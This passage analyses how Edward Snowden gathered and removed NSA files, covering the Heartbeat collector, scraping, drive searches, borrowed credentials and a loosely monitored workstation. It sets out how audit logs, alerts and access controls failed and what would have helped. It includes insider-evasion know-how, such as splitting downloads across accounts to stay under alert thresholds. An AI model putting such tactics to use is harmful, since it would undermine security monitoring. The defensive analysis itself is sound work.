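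None of these accounts mentions anyone comparing the files on the drive with the task Snowden said he was doing. According to NPR, his supervisors did not realize he was making digital copies of the secret documents. In the interview carried by SBS, the NSA's technology director, Lonny Anderson, said Snowden had used his job as a "cover for action", an intelligence term for an innocent reason to be doing something. Anderson said that if the agency was negligent, it was in allowing Snowden "some form of anonymity" while he moved the data, because "someone wasn't watching all of that".

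### Telling theft from maintenance

Suppose a supervisor asks an administrator to move 3,000 documents from an old SharePoint server to a new one. He runs a tool that requests each document from the old server and saves it on the new one. The next day he runs the same tool but saves the documents on his personal drive, intending to steal them. On both days, the old server's log shows that his account requested 3,000 documents in quick succession and had permission to open every one. The volume of traffic is also the same, which helps explain why Snowden's copying set off none of the NSA's traffic alerts.

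Automated requests alone are weak evidence of misuse. People use crawlers to search, index and back up websites, and a backup program also requests pages faster than anyone could read them.

To tell the two days apart, a detector would need data on where the copies went. The old server's log might not include this, so the detector would have to combine it with records from the administrator's computer and from the server that holds the personal drives. Even copying to a personal drive might be innocent, because an administrator may need to store files there temporarily while he rebuilds a server. In that case, the files should be gone from the drive when the job is finished.

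The detector would also need a record of what the administrator had been told to do. If the work order covers 3,000 documents and he copies 3,400, an analyst has to ask about only 400. This is far more useful than an alert about a large transfer, but someone has to write down which files are to move, where and by when, in a form that software can compare with the logs. That person can't be the administrator, who could write an order to fit whatever he wanted to copy. Writing these orders would be a lot of work for an office that moves files every day.

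Richard Bejtlich, then chief security strategist at the security company FireEye, told the Times that most organisations assume anyone inside the network is supposed to be there. He added that this didn't explain why the NSA wasn't more vigilant about "excessive activity". But activity can only be judged excessive against what a job requires, and the NSA seems to have had no usable record of what Snowden's job required.

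With such a record, some of Snowden's copying should have stood out. His known file-moving duties involved SharePoint servers inside the NSA, which doesn't explain why he needed other agencies' webpages or hundreds of thousands of blank Army messages. But a broadly worded assignment could have covered even these. If his boss approved Heartbeat, as Snowden says, gathering documents from other agencies was also part of his job.

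## Heartbeat, the document index Snowden says he built

In his memoir, *Permanent Record*, Snowden describes Heartbeat as a kind of internal news service for NSA Hawaii. It gathered new documents from several agencies' networks, picked out some for each officer to read and kept a full copy of everything. Peter Koop, who writes the Electrospaces weblog, examines the passages on Heartbeat in his *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019). He criticizes the book harshly but does not deny that the program existed.

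Snowden says he had already designed something similar in Japan, where he started work for the NSA in 2009. Sites there often lacked the bandwidth to send backup copies to headquarters. His system, EPICSHELTER, scanned the files at each site and sent a file to headquarters only if the agency had no copy there. Koop suspects that it handled only documents written by NSA staff, not intercepted communications, and notes that nobody has published an original document about it. Heartbeat worked much the same way in the other direction, bringing copies to an outlying site.

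### From a private collection to an official one

Snowden was the only employee of the Office of Information Sharing in the Kunia tunnel. He wrote scripts to do his routine work, which left him time to read. He insists that his search for abuses "began not with the copying of documents, but with the reading of them". He started with "readboards", digital bulletin boards where each NSA site posted news and updates, and saved whatever interested him.

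Then someone complained that he had exceeded his storage quota. Snowden responded by sharing the collection with his colleagues, which gave him a reason to collect from more and more sources. In the memoir he calls this "the perfect cover".

The complaint may have been the fellow administrator's question about his full drive. If so, it perversely helped turn a private collection that had outgrown its storage limit into an official project.

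Snowden says his boss approved an automated readboard, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The program continually scanned for new posts on NSANet, on the CIA's and FBI's networks and on JWICS, and looked for documents it did not already have.
2. It copied each new document in full. An ordinary news reader fetches only a title and a few details, and leaves the article where it is. Snowden's reason for taking everything was that a power failure or cyberattack might cut Hawaii off from headquarters, and the staff would then need their own copies.
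3. It made up a feed for each officer, based on the officer's office, clearance and interests.
4. It kept the copies on a server. According to a summary of the memoir by Shortform, a company that condenses books, only Snowden managed this server, and he could search everything on it at once.

### What Gellman and the NSA add

By the time Koop next wrote about Heartbeat, Barton Gellman had published his own account of Snowden, *Dark Mirror* (2020), which has a chapter named after the program. Gellman was well placed to check Snowden's story because he had direct access to Snowden and the documents, and was in contact with top intelligence officials past and present (Michigan Public, 2020). *Excerpts from Dark Mirror* (2020) quotes Rick Ledgett of the NSA. Gellman did not simply trust Snowden, and Pennisi's review of *Dark Mirror* quotes him complaining about Snowden's "instrumental approach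 to truth".

But the book reproduces no NSA document about Heartbeat. Koop indexed the book's documents and cover names in *NSA documents and cover names from the book Dark Mirror* (2020), and his entry for Heartbeat is tentative, even though he had page references to it from both books. He describes it as "apparently" a data handling system that Snowden designed, or a successor to EPICSHELTER, or an index of surveillance systems. An index of surveillance systems would differ from a news service, since it would list the NSA's methods of collecting intelligence rather than gather its staff's documents.

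The strongest support for Snowden's account comes from the NSA. In May 2014, more than five years before the memoir, Ledgett told Vanity Fair that Snowden's work included copying files from the agency's central computers on the mainland to servers in Hawaii, "building up stockpiles of data there that the island could use". He called the assignment "perfect cover for stealing the data". The magazine put the number of files in the millions and said they were copied in case of a power outage or a cyberattack, the same two reasons Snowden later gave.

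Ledgett did not mention Heartbeat by name. He described a task the agency gave Snowden, whereas Snowden says he proposed the project and his boss accepted it. Snowden's version also covers other agencies' networks, while Ledgett spoke only of the NSA's. Still, the two men are more likely remembering one project differently than describing two, since both describe a project that Snowden ran as a contractor, in the same year, to stock Hawaii with documents in case of an outage.

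Two other accounts repeat Ledgett's explanation without adding independent evidence. Bryan Burrough, the lead writer of the Vanity Fair article, gave it in a radio interview carried by WFDD, but spoke of "hundreds of thousands, maybe millions of pages" rather than millions of files. The magazine's editor, Carter (2014), described it as a backup of the agency's "vast holdings" in *EDWARD SNOWDEN and the SECURITY-INDUSTRIAL COMPLEX*. The agreement between Ledgett and the memoir is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Snowden had answered the magazine's questions and could have read Ledgett's explanation before writing the book. Still, Ledgett had no obvious reason to invent an admission that embarrassed the NSA.

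### Who approved it, and when it ran

Snowden is the only source for the approval. It would help to know whether his boss worked for Dell or the NSA, since a Dell manager could assign him the work but presumably couldn't permit him to copy the CIA's pages.

It would also help to know what Snowden told his boss. By his own account, the hoarding came before the official purpose. A supervisor who heard only about outages and convenient news feeds could have approved the project in good faith without understanding what he was approving. That would fit what officials told NPR about supervisors who suspected nothing, if the officials meant the copies Snowden made for himself.

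Snowden must have run Heartbeat for less than a year, because his job with Dell in Hawaii lasted about a year and he first needed time to automate his work and build up the private collection. Koop dates Snowden's preparations for leaking to August 2012. If Snowden was by then sorting files that Heartbeat had gathered, the program was working by that summer, which would fit the start of the mass downloading in July. But he could also have been sorting files from his earlier collection.

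### Why an approved collector looks normal

A program that collects documents for a whole office usually logs in to other servers with an account of its own, called a service account. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such program checks 40 readboards every ten minutes and finds 2,000 new documents a day. The servers' logs then show

40 × 144 = 5,760 checks a day,

plus the 2,000 downloads, and they show much the same again the next day. An analyst who opened 2,000 documents in a day ought to worry somebody. For this account it is normal, and monitoring software that learns what is usual for each account will learn to expect it.

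If the program's manager decides to steal documents, he can take them from his own server, because the program has already copied them there from the other agencies' servers. However many he opens or copies, the original servers record nothing new. Unless the log of his reading also goes to a computer that someone else controls, it exists only on the machine he administers, where he may be able to alter it.

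The written work order for a program like Heartbeat would be to copy everything new, so no administrator could exceed it. Comparing the copying with the order might expose an ordinary theft, but it would not help much here. A reviewer would instead have to compare the documents leaving the server with the ones the officers had asked to read. A bulk copy from the server to one desktop computer would then stand out, though the manager could still call it a backup or a test.

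The manager can also see more than any of the people he serves. A feed that respects clearances has to draw on a store that contains everything any of its readers may see. If one officer may read 30,000 documents and another may read a different 30,000, with 20,000 in common, the store must hold

30,000 + 30,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 documents.

Its manager can open 10,000 more documents than either officer, and the gap grows with every office that joins. In effect, Heartbeat's feeds roughly limited readers to what they needed to know, but did not limit the man who ran the program. The agency had mostly failed to build need-to-know limits into its servers.

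According to WFDD, Burrough said in an interview that the NSA used the Hawaii assignment to explain how Snowden could reach "many niches he should not have otherwise been able to access". But if Lonny Anderson was right that Snowden's clearance alone gave him access to most of what he took, Heartbeat mainly gave him a good reason to gather documents he could already have opened one at a time.

The NSA has not published the logs that would show which account Heartbeat used. If it ran under Snowden's own name, the servers would have recorded him as requesting every document. The copying would then have been easier to trace afterwards but not much easier to stop, because anyone who asked about it would have heard that his boss had approved it. To Koop, Snowden sounds almost proud in his memoir of how easily he got around audit controls and an internal monitoring system called MIDNIGHTRIDER,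 but he may not have had many controls to get around, since Heartbeat was approved.

Besides Heartbeat, another kind of approved automatic search brought Snowden secrets. In an October 2019 podcast interview, which Koop summarised, Snowden said he had helped a neighbouring team with "dirty word searches", which look for terms that should not appear on a system to find documents stored at too low a level of security. One search in 2012 turned up a draft of a highly restricted report on STELLARWIND, the secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush set up after the September 11 attacks. A member of the NSA inspector general's staff had left it on the wrong system during a visit to Hawaii. Snowden's job was to delete the draft, but he read all of it first. The search was designed to pick out the documents he was least supposed to see, so their secrecy depended on the person handling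 the results.

### Whether Heartbeat was the scraping in the House report

The House Intelligence Committee described Snowden using wget and DownThemAll to download files from nearly the same networks that Heartbeat covered. According to Koop, the memoir does not mention either tool, but in a video appearance in August 2019 Snowden said he "wrote some scrapers". A program that gathers documents from readboards needs some kind of scraper, so some of the downloading that the committee described as theft may be the same downloading that Snowden describes as a service to his colleagues.

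Koop points out that censors blacked out two sections of the House report directly after the passage on the tools. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee knew of an approved program, and the absence of Heartbeat from the published text is not evidence against Snowden.

The two accounts probably overlap only partly. A browser add-on such as DownThemAll is better suited to a person downloading a batch of files than to a program that scans day and night. The 374,000 blank documents from an Army message system fit Snowden's description of Heartbeat even less well. He says it looked for documents that were new and unique, so if it compared their contents, it should have kept one blank page and skipped the rest. It may have compared only titles or addresses, but an Army message system is not a readboard, and a separate bulk download is the simpler explanation.

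There is also reason to doubt Snowden's statement that nearly all the documents he disclosed came through Heartbeat. By his own account, the STELLARWIND draft first reached him another way. *NSA documents and cover names from the book Dark Mirror* dates the slides on PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting data from American internet companies, to April 2013, by which time he had left Dell. He may still have been able to use Heartbeat after he changed jobs, but nobody has established that he could.

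The largest exception is a set of about 22,000 reports containing intercepted e-mails and instant messages, which he gave to Gellman. Glenn Greenwald wrote that Snowden took the Booz Allen job to reach the NSA's stores of raw intercepts. If the reports came from there and "nearly all" means at least 90 percent, Snowden must have disclosed at least

22,000 ÷ 0.10 = 220,000 documents.

In November 2013 General Alexander estimated the number exposed at between 50,000 and 200,000. Snowden's statement could be accurate if he was thinking of internal memos and slides and did not count intercepts as documents, but it is hard to defend as a description of everything he handed over.

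The committee's total is also questionable, because if Snowden's job was to copy perhaps millions of files to Hawaii, much of the downloading in the NSA's logs was legitimate work. To count what he stole, investigators had to separate the copies he made for the agency from those he made for himself, possibly with the same program. Alexander's admission about the limits of the NSA's count suggests that they never fully managed it.

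## Colleagues' network drives and passwords

The scraping tools, and Heartbeat if Snowden's account of it is right, collected documents that offices had posted on internal websites for other people to read. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden then used his administrator privileges to search files that NSA employees had stored for themselves on their personal network drives, and copied whatever interested him. A personal network drive is a folder on a central server that one employee uses like a disk in her own computer.

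This, too, comes from the NSA's October 2014 paper on Snowden's methods. The NSA later counted the drives in a March 2016 document, but censors removed the number from the published text, leaving only the words "at least". The committee's summary mentions the privacy of "thousands of government employees and contractors", but that is not an estimate of how many drives he searched, because it also covers the passwords and the personal details of intelligence employees in the files he took.

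Snowden does not specifically answer this claim in any of the statements quoted here. When the longer text came out, he tweeted that it was "rifled with obvious falsehoods" and that its core claims were "made without evidence", according to International Business Times' *Edward Snowden still in contact with Russian intelligence, Congressional report claims*, but this is too general to count as a denial. emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a very hostile page-by-page reading, mocked the committee's concern for NSA employees' privacy but did not dispute that the searches took place, though an outside critic had no means of checking. The claim is one of the better-supported parts of the story because it has a written forensic source and no specific denial.

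Some of the drives belonged to people involved in a hiring decision for a job Snowden had applied for, and he searched them for files about human resources, promotion and hiring. The committee did not name the job, but it may have been the one he sought in 2012 with Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. These searches are hard to reconcile with the idea that he collected files only to expose surveillance. He could have wanted the job for the secrets it would give him access to, but searching the hiring panel's files also served his own interests as an applicant.

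### Why an administrator can read the drives

A backup program must read every file to copy it, and an administrator needs access to an employee's folder to restore a report she deleted by mistake. Administrators who can bypass permissions on a server can therefore usually do so on personal drives too.

An administrator who can back up files has more access than the work needs. He doesn't have to read a report to back it up, but a server that lets him copy it for the backup will usually let him copy it for himself too.

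Personal drives can also expose restricted documents. An analyst with access to a restricted library may save one of its reports on her own drive to work on it. The library's restrictions don't apply to that copy, so the administrator of the drives may be able to open it even if he has no access to the library. Snowden may have searched the drives for this reason, though the published text does not show how many restricted documents he found there.

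Encryption can separate looking after a file from reading it, but only if the administrator can't get the key. If the server holds the key, encryption is no more use here than against the scraping tools, because an administrator can give his own account permission. The alternative is to encrypt the file on the employee's computer before it goes to the server, and to keep the key somewhere else, such as on a smart card she carries. The administrator can still back up, move, restore or delete the file, but all he sees is scrambled data. Guessing the key is hopeless. A 256-bit key has

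2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years to try them all.

People can still share files encrypted this way. The employee's computer encrypts the document once, with a key made for that document, and then encrypts that key separately for each reader. A document with twelve readers has twelve encrypted copies of its key, and none is for the administrator.

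With this method, an employee who loses her card loses access to her files, so organisations keep spare keys. Whoever holds the spares can read everything, so that person should not also run the storage. The server also can't search the contents of the files, which rules out the kind of check for misplaced secrets that Snowden once helped with.

Encryption doesn't help much either if the same administrator controls the computer the employee uses to open her files. Snowden made a similar point in an online Q&A in January 2014. According to BuzzFeed News' *9 Things We Learned About Edward Snowden During His Live Q&A*, he wrote that "properly implemented strong encryption works", but it can't protect anyone whose keys have been stolen.

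Snowden could search the drives and copy documents from them, so either the NSA had not used encryption to keep those documents from him, or he had found a way to get the keys. The first is much more likely.

### The password claims, August 2013 to January 2014

Snowden's administrator rights let him open colleagues' network drives without their passwords. The evidence for separate claims that he used other people's credentials is more mixed.

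NBC News made the first such claim in August 2013, which Talking Points Memo relayed in *Edward Snowden Impersonated NSA Officials To Access Some Docs*. An anonymous intelligence official said NSA investigators had found multiple instances of Snowden opening documents on NSANet with other employees' user profiles, which he could create and modify as an administrator. He supposedly opened the most sensitive documents with the profiles of people whose clearances were higher than his own "top secret" one.

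No ordinary US clearance is higher than top secret, so the officials presumably meant people with access to specially restricted programmes. Their seniority is also unclear. Hopkins, in *Edward Snowden accused of impersonating NSA officials*, wrote that the NSA was still trying to identify the ranking officials Snowden had impersonated. He attributed the story to the agency, although NBC's source was anonymous.

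An official told NPR that anyone with the right clearance could access the leaked documents. If so, Snowden would have needed other people's profiles for few or none of them.

A November 2013 Reuters story, reposted by BusinessTech as *Snowden had help accessing NSA material* (2013), reported a different method, in which Snowden asked colleagues for their passwords. One source, whom Reuters described as close to several government investigations, said that a "handful" of agency employees had given Snowden their login details. Investigators had identified and questioned them, and the agency had removed them from their assignments. A second source said that Snowden "may have persuaded" between 20 and 25 people at the NSA's regional operations centre in Hawaii to give him their passwords by saying he needed them for his work as a systems administrator.

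The smaller number has better support, although the larger one got most of the attention. The source for the smaller number described something that had already happened to particular people, whereas the source for the larger one gave only a possibility. The figures might also measure different things, such as the number of people the agency had disciplined and the number investigators wanted to question.

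The excuse Snowden reportedly gave colleagues, that he needed their passwords for his work as an administrator, also doesn't seem to fit the reported dates. Reuters wrote that he had worked at the Hawaii site for about a month that spring, which sounds like his time with Booz Allen, when he was an analyst. If he did give that excuse, he more likely gave it during his year with Dell, or else his colleagues still thought of him as an administrator.

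Dark Reading's *How Did Snowden Do It?* repeated the claim in stronger terms, reporting that Snowden had "coerced" several colleagues, though neither of Reuters' sources had described any pressure.

Snowden responded to the Reuters report on January 23, 2014, in the online session where he also discussed encryption. A retired army officer asked whether he had considered his co-workers' privacy while stealing their login details. Snowden replied that the report was "simply wrong" and added, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers." This was by far the shortest of his 13 answers, according to *Snowden live chat* (Hamann, 2014).

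The reply clearly contradicts the figure of 20 to 25. It is less clear about the "handful", because someone who tricked three people could truthfully deny tricking an army. Denying that he "stole" passwords also doesn't rule out that colleagues agreed to hand them over, which isn't stealing in the usual sense. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* pointed out that Reuters had not directly accused him of stealing. Snowden also did not deny using anyone else's account. The Washington Post's *Snowden denies stealing passwords to access secret files* (2014) noted that he gave no new details of how he had obtained the documents.

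Snowden's denial doesn't rule out that a few colleagues knowingly let him use their credentials. He was answering a hostile question in two sentences, though, and may not have weighed every word, so it would be unfair to read too much into his phrasing.

### The NSA memo of February 10, 2014

Eighteen days after the denial, Bauman, the NSA's legislative affairs director, sent Congress his memo about one such colleague. An NSA civilian had admitted to FBI agents on June 18, 2013, less than two weeks after the first published story, that he let Snowden use his PKI certificate to open classified information on NSANet. He knew Snowden did not have permission for this access. He also typed his PKI password at Snowden's terminal at Snowden's request. According to the memo, Snowden captured the password without the civilian's knowledge and used it to gain "even greater access".

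The memo refers to particular classified information on NSANet that the agency had previously denied Snowden. Braun (2014), in *NSA*, an Associated Press story, took the memo to mean that the agency had denied Snowden access to the network itself. That can't be right, because he used NSANet every day for his job.

The memo's claim that the civilian shared his access is better supported than its claim that Snowden captured the password. The civilian confessed to lending his certificate and typing his password, which cost him his career, so there is little reason to doubt that he did both. But he can't have confessed to the capture, because by the NSA's own account he didn't know about it. Investigators must have learned of it some other way, perhaps from traces on Snowden's computer, and the memo doesn't explain how.

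The password capture is also the only part of the memo that Snowden's denial clearly contradicts. Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* treated the memo as contradicting his statements in general. If Snowden secretly recorded the password, "I never stole any passwords" was false in any normal sense. But he could have borrowed the certificate without stealing a password or tricking an army of people. The capture probably happened, since the NSA was making a specific statement to Congress about a case the FBI was investigating, although nobody has published the evidence for it.

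The civilian knew he was giving Snowden access that Snowden wasn't supposed to have, whereas Reuters had written of colleagues providing passwords "unwittingly". According to the memo, he didn't know that Snowden had captured his password or intended to disclose the information.

The NSA first suspended the civilian's access to sensitive compartmented information. On November 20, 2013, five months after his admission, it revoked his clearance and told him that it proposed to dismiss him. He remained an employee while he could appeal, but resigned on January 10, 2014, and had not appealed by the time of the memo.

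The memo also implicated an active-duty service member and a contractor. The NSA barred both from its information and buildings in August 2013 and left any further discipline to their employers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden*, the memo does not describe what these two did or make clear whether all three had worked with Snowden in Hawaii. The two may also have shared passwords, or they may have broken some other rule.

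Three people would fit Reuters' "handful", but nothing in the memo supports the figure of 20 to 25. Others may have received milder punishments that the NSA did not mention, but three months after the Reuters story, the agency still listed only three people as implicated.

The memo gives little support to NBC's story either. It confirms that Snowden used another person's identity, but through a borrowed certificate, not an administrator's power over user profiles. If he could have opened everything by changing profiles, he would hardly have needed to ask the civilian for help. The memo also does not indicate that the civilian was a top official.

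In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for their credentials. Its source was an NSA briefing on July 22, 2013, and the published footnotes cite nothing later for "several". The briefing took place more than three months before Reuters reported the borrowed credentials, but it was also early in the investigation, less than seven weeks after the first story on the leaks. On this evidence, Snowden certainly used one colleague's credentials and probably asked a few others for theirs.

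### What borrowed credentials do to an audit log

An audit log typically records the time, account, computer and action, but the account is always the credential owner's, even when someone else is using it. If Snowden opened a document with the civilian's certificate, the log would have shown the civilian opening it.

A false entry in the log is more damaging than a gap. An investigator who finds a gap knows that something is missing, but a false entry looks just like a true one and can direct suspicion at an innocent person. Once people are known to share passwords, a guilty employee can also blame somebody who borrowed hers.

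Even a confession does not repair the record. Take an analyst who opens 100 documents a day for 60 working days and lends her certificate to a colleague, who opens another 1,500. The log then has

100 × 60 + 1,500 = 7,500

entries under her name. She can tell investigators about the loan, but she is unlikely to remember which 6,000 documents she opened herself. They may have to treat all 7,500 as possibly stolen. This is one way in which an estimate of what someone took can be too high. If she never mentions the loan, the estimate will be 1,500 too low.

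Borrowed accounts can also defeat alerts. An alert might go off when one account opens more than 500 documents in a day. A thief who copied 4,900 a day, the average implied by the NSA's total for Snowden, would trigger it with one account but not if he split the copying evenly among ten, because each would open only 490. Nobody has shown that Snowden spread his downloads this way.

In the DataBreaches.net post *Snowden persuaded other NSA workers to give up passwords*, Dissent (2013) pointed out that borrowed logins would have made it even harder for investigators to determine what Snowden had downloaded. According to BusinessTech, people familiar with the damage assessments said he had also obscured some of the electronic traces.

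Investigators can sometimes work out who used an account by comparing the log with other records. If files were opened from an employee's account while she was on leave, someone else was using it. Knowing which computer was used can also help. The civilian typed his password at Snowden's terminal, so a log that included the terminal would have shown the civilian's certificate in use at Snowden's desk. That wouldn't have proved misuse, because people do log in at each other's desks, but investigators would have known whom to question.

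The drive searches were probably easier to reconstruct. If Snowden used his own administrator account, the log would have recorded the searches under his name, which may be how the NSA counted the drives.

### Why staff give administrators their passwords

After the Reuters story, many readers found it hard to believe that NSA employees would give anyone their passwords. One commenter on Schneier's *Another Snowden* (2013) thought the people Snowden approached were probably not technical staff, and warned others that their own organisations employed people who would make the same mistake.

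Administrators usually ask for a password for an ordinary reason. An employee's e-mail won't open, and the administrator needs to see the fault with her settings and permissions. The quickest way is to log in as her. She wants the problem fixed, fixing it is his job, and he already seems to have access to everything. An IT specialist who commented on Dissent's post said he had tested people's willingness to give up passwords, and that when they needed his help "they will do almost anything".

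In an intelligence agency, a clearance adds to this trust. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Reuters that a person with a clearance, especially one who has passed a polygraph, is considered an insider and "presumed to be trustworthy". Refusing a cleared colleague's request can feel like accusing him of something.

The civilian typed the password himself and may have thought this let him help without revealing it. But a password is only as safe as the computer it is typed on, and he typed his on the computer of Snowden, a systems administrator.

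Another commenter on Dissent's post asked why an administrator would need to ask for a colleague's password when he could reset it and log in with the new one. One answer is that a reset locks the owner out, so she notices, and normally leaves a record under the administrator's name. A certificate is also harder to take over this way because its password usually unlocks a secret key that the administrator doesn't have.

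Administrators have few honest reasons to ask for a password if the organisation provides other ways to do the work. An administrator can watch the employee's screen while she stays logged in and shows him the problem. He can reproduce the fault with a test account that has the same settings but can access only dummy documents. If he must open her files, the system can grant him temporary access under his own name, so that the log shows him acting on her account. The organisation can then forbid administrators to ask for passwords, and an employee who gets such a request will know that something is wrong.

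A physical token, such as a smart card that keeps its secret key on the card, protects even people who break the rule. Someone who captures the password can't log in after the owner has left with the card. Intelligence agencies were slow to adopt such measures. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that the CIA still did not require a token or other second proof of identity from general or privileged users of its main systems. The NSA also took years to put its later login controls for administrators in place.

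A token would probably have limited what Snowden could do with the captured password, but it would not have stopped the civilian from helping him. The civilian was willing to log in at Snowden's terminal and could have brought his token with him. To prevent that, the system would have to accept each certificate only at its owner's desk, but then an analyst whose computer had broken down could not use the one next to it.

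## Removing the files and moving to Booz Allen, August 2012 to June 2013

Whether Snowden collected a document with a scraping tool, from a colleague's drive or with a borrowed certificate, the copy was still inside the NSA. To give it to anyone else, he had to move it from the classified network onto something he could carry out of the building.

### Taking files off the network

Different controls apply to these steps. Within a network, permissions limit what an account can open, and alerts flag abnormal traffic. The main control on taking files out is the limit on who can write them to removable media, such as USB drives and discs. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so somebody has to use removable media to bring in software updates and carry data out to partners. The NSA authorizes particular people, called data transfer agents, to do this.

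The House Intelligence Committee drew the same distinction in a footnote. As an administrator, Snowden had authority to move large quantities of data within the NSA's network, but not to take data off it to later put on removable media and disclose. Taking the files away was the better point at which to stop him, because the copying within the network, which the committee called "Step 1", looked like his ordinary work and the removal did not.

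Two of the "relatively simple changes" that the committee listed in 2016 concern this later step. One was to physically disable removable media on the workstations of people who had no work reason to use it. The other was two-person control, which requires a second authorized person to take part in each transfer. Two-person control would probably have hindered Snowden more while he worked for Dell, because an administrator can usually give a work reason for needing a USB drive, but he would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague for every transfer.

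### The thin-on-thick workstation

In late August 2012, Snowden requested a thin-on-thick workstation for his desk, an ordinary desktop computer that NSA Hawaii was using only to run virtual desktops. Such machines were common at the site, so he needed no special approval. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that the setup "opened up a loophole for Snowden to exploit" and found no evidence that the NSA knew of this vulnerability.

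The published text does not explain the loophole. The committee wrote that Snowden knew the NSA logged what users did on ordinary desktops. It then turned to what he knew about auditing controls, but censors blacked out the rest of that sentence and most of what follows. A footnote cites an NSA document called "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive", but the passage it supports is also missing.

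Privacy SOS's *If NSA doesn't know what Snowden took* relayed an early NBC story that Snowden had used a "thin client" to reach NSA data from Hawaii. NBC's anonymous sources were probably using the term loosely, since the committee specifically blamed the thin-on-thick arrangement.

According to Peter Koop's *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, Snowden says he found an old Dell computer in a forgotten corner and used it to search and sort his files, which was difficult on the NSA's monitored machines. Koop thinks this was the thin-on-thick workstation. If so, Snowden's account differs from the committee's on whether he asked for the machine or came across it. The committee's version has better support because it cites a written NSA answer to a question about this workstation. There may also have been more than one computer.

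An approval process might not have made much difference, since administrators commonly want a spare desktop. Refusing Snowden one would also have left the same loophole at many other desks, so the NSA needed to examine the design.

Snowden was taking documents off the network by September 2012. That month he took a test for a job with Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. According to the committee, he passed because he had found the test and its answers among the documents he had removed. The unit offered him a post at around $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000, and he stayed with Dell.

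### The job at Booz Allen

Snowden first tried to contact Glenn Greenwald on December 1, 2012, and reached the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January. By the time he changed employers at the end of March 2013, he had been in touch with journalists, or trying to reach them, for four months.

His new job with Booz Allen Hamilton was at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which helped defend US military networks against foreign hackers. Koop dates his start to March 30. After two weeks of training at NSA headquarters, Snowden worked in the agency's new Hawaii building from mid-April to mid-May.

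Snowden has given more than one reason for taking the job. In June 2013 he told the South China Morning Post that it gave him access to "lists of machines all over the world the NSA hacked". In his memoir he says he wanted to see how analysts used XKEYSCORE, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic. Greenwald wrote that Snowden accepted a pay cut to get access to the NSA's raw intercepts. These reasons are compatible, since all three concern material that his work for Dell had not given him. The pay cut is also consistent with his refusal of the hacking unit's offer, because a contractor's reduced salary could still have been well above $70,000.

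The House Intelligence Committee agreed that the new job gave him access to more documents and wrote that he later removed many of them. His new desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, so to get the documents out he drove back after hours to his old desk in the Kunia tunnel, twenty minutes away. His new job never required him to go there, and the committee concluded that he had no reason to do so except to remove documents. The published text does not give the number of visits, but they must have taken place within about seven weeks.

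### Access that outlasts a job

Snowden needed the access from both jobs to take these last documents. As an analyst, he could open files that had been closed to him before. He apparently couldn't get them out from his new desk, but he could from his old one.

Offices that handle money have long dealt with the same problem. Suppose one clerk approves invoices and another pays them, so that neither can steal alone. If the first clerk moves to the payments desk and keeps her right to approve invoices, she can approve a false invoice and pay it herself, even though each permission was reasonable when she received it.

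Snowden's return visits after he changed jobs show that he could still enter the tunnel and use the workstation there, but not that he still had administrator rights. Koop raises that possibility only as a question.

Old access tends to remain in place because employees have little reason to report it, whereas they quickly ask for help when they can't open files they need. Snowden's change of employer may have made this worse, because Dell no longer supervised him and Booz Allen had little reason to know which desk he had used for Dell. Only the NSA could see both jobs.

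Cancelling everything on the day of a transfer can disrupt work, because a successor may need help for a few weeks. A practical compromise is to give each old permission an end date and make the new manager ask for any extension. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people at a site change jobs in a year and each keeps unneeded access for 90 days. At any time, about

300 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 74 people

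have such access. Someone could compare a list that short with the door records by hand. Most of the visits it turned up would be innocent, such as a person collecting belongings or meeting a friend, but an analyst who kept returning at night to a building where he no longer worked would deserve a question.

The visits also complicate the argument about monitoring software in Hawaii, because software on the computers in the new building would not have recorded what he did in the tunnel. An investigator would have needed records from both places.

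### How his absence came to light

On May 15, 2013, Snowden told his Booz Allen supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment on the US mainland. He flew to Hong Kong four days later. He had previously told the supervisor that he had epilepsy. The House Intelligence Committee noted that he never produced a diagnosis, though according to Koop he had taken four months' leave for the condition before moving to Hawaii.

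Snowden's leave ended on Friday, May 31. Booz Allen started looking for him on Monday, June 3, and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on June 5. Greenwald's first article appeared the same day.

That was 328 days after July 12, 2012, when the committee says the mass downloading began. Snowden left for Hong Kong 17 days before the end of that period.

The starting date is open to challenge because, as emptywheel pointed out in its page-by-page reading of the House report, Snowden has described the July downloading as part of moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. If that is true, the count should start later. But the hacking unit's test shows that he was removing documents by September 30 at the latest, which was still 248 days before June 5.

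In the published record, Booz Allen reported Snowden to NSA security because he was absent from work, and there is no mention of an earlier alarm about missing documents. The company can hardly be blamed for not searching for him while he was on leave, and it reported him two days after he failed to return. If it had reported him on the morning of June 3, the NSA would have learned only that an analyst was missing, and Snowden had already been in Hong Kong for two weeks.

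### From 1.7 million documents to 1,200

In early February 2014, intelligence officials told a House committee hearing that Snowden had accessed roughly 1.7 million files, according to Scripps News and Time. The 2016 House report gives a lower figure of about 1.5 million documents "removed", and the House Intelligence Committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), also gives an estimate of 1.5 million.

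Files that Snowden opened without copying can't fully explain the gap between the 1.7 million files officials said he accessed and the 1.5 million counted as removed. The 1.5 million leaves out 374,000 blank documents, and emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) adds them back to get almost 1.9 million. Snowden can't have downloaded more files than he accessed, so the 1.7 million must come from a different count, perhaps an earlier one or one that treated the blank files differently.

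"Removed" is also ambiguous, because the committee's footnote distinguishes taking data off the network from putting it on removable media. A document could therefore have left the network without leaving the building, and the published text doesn't make clear how many of the 1.5 million documents left the building.

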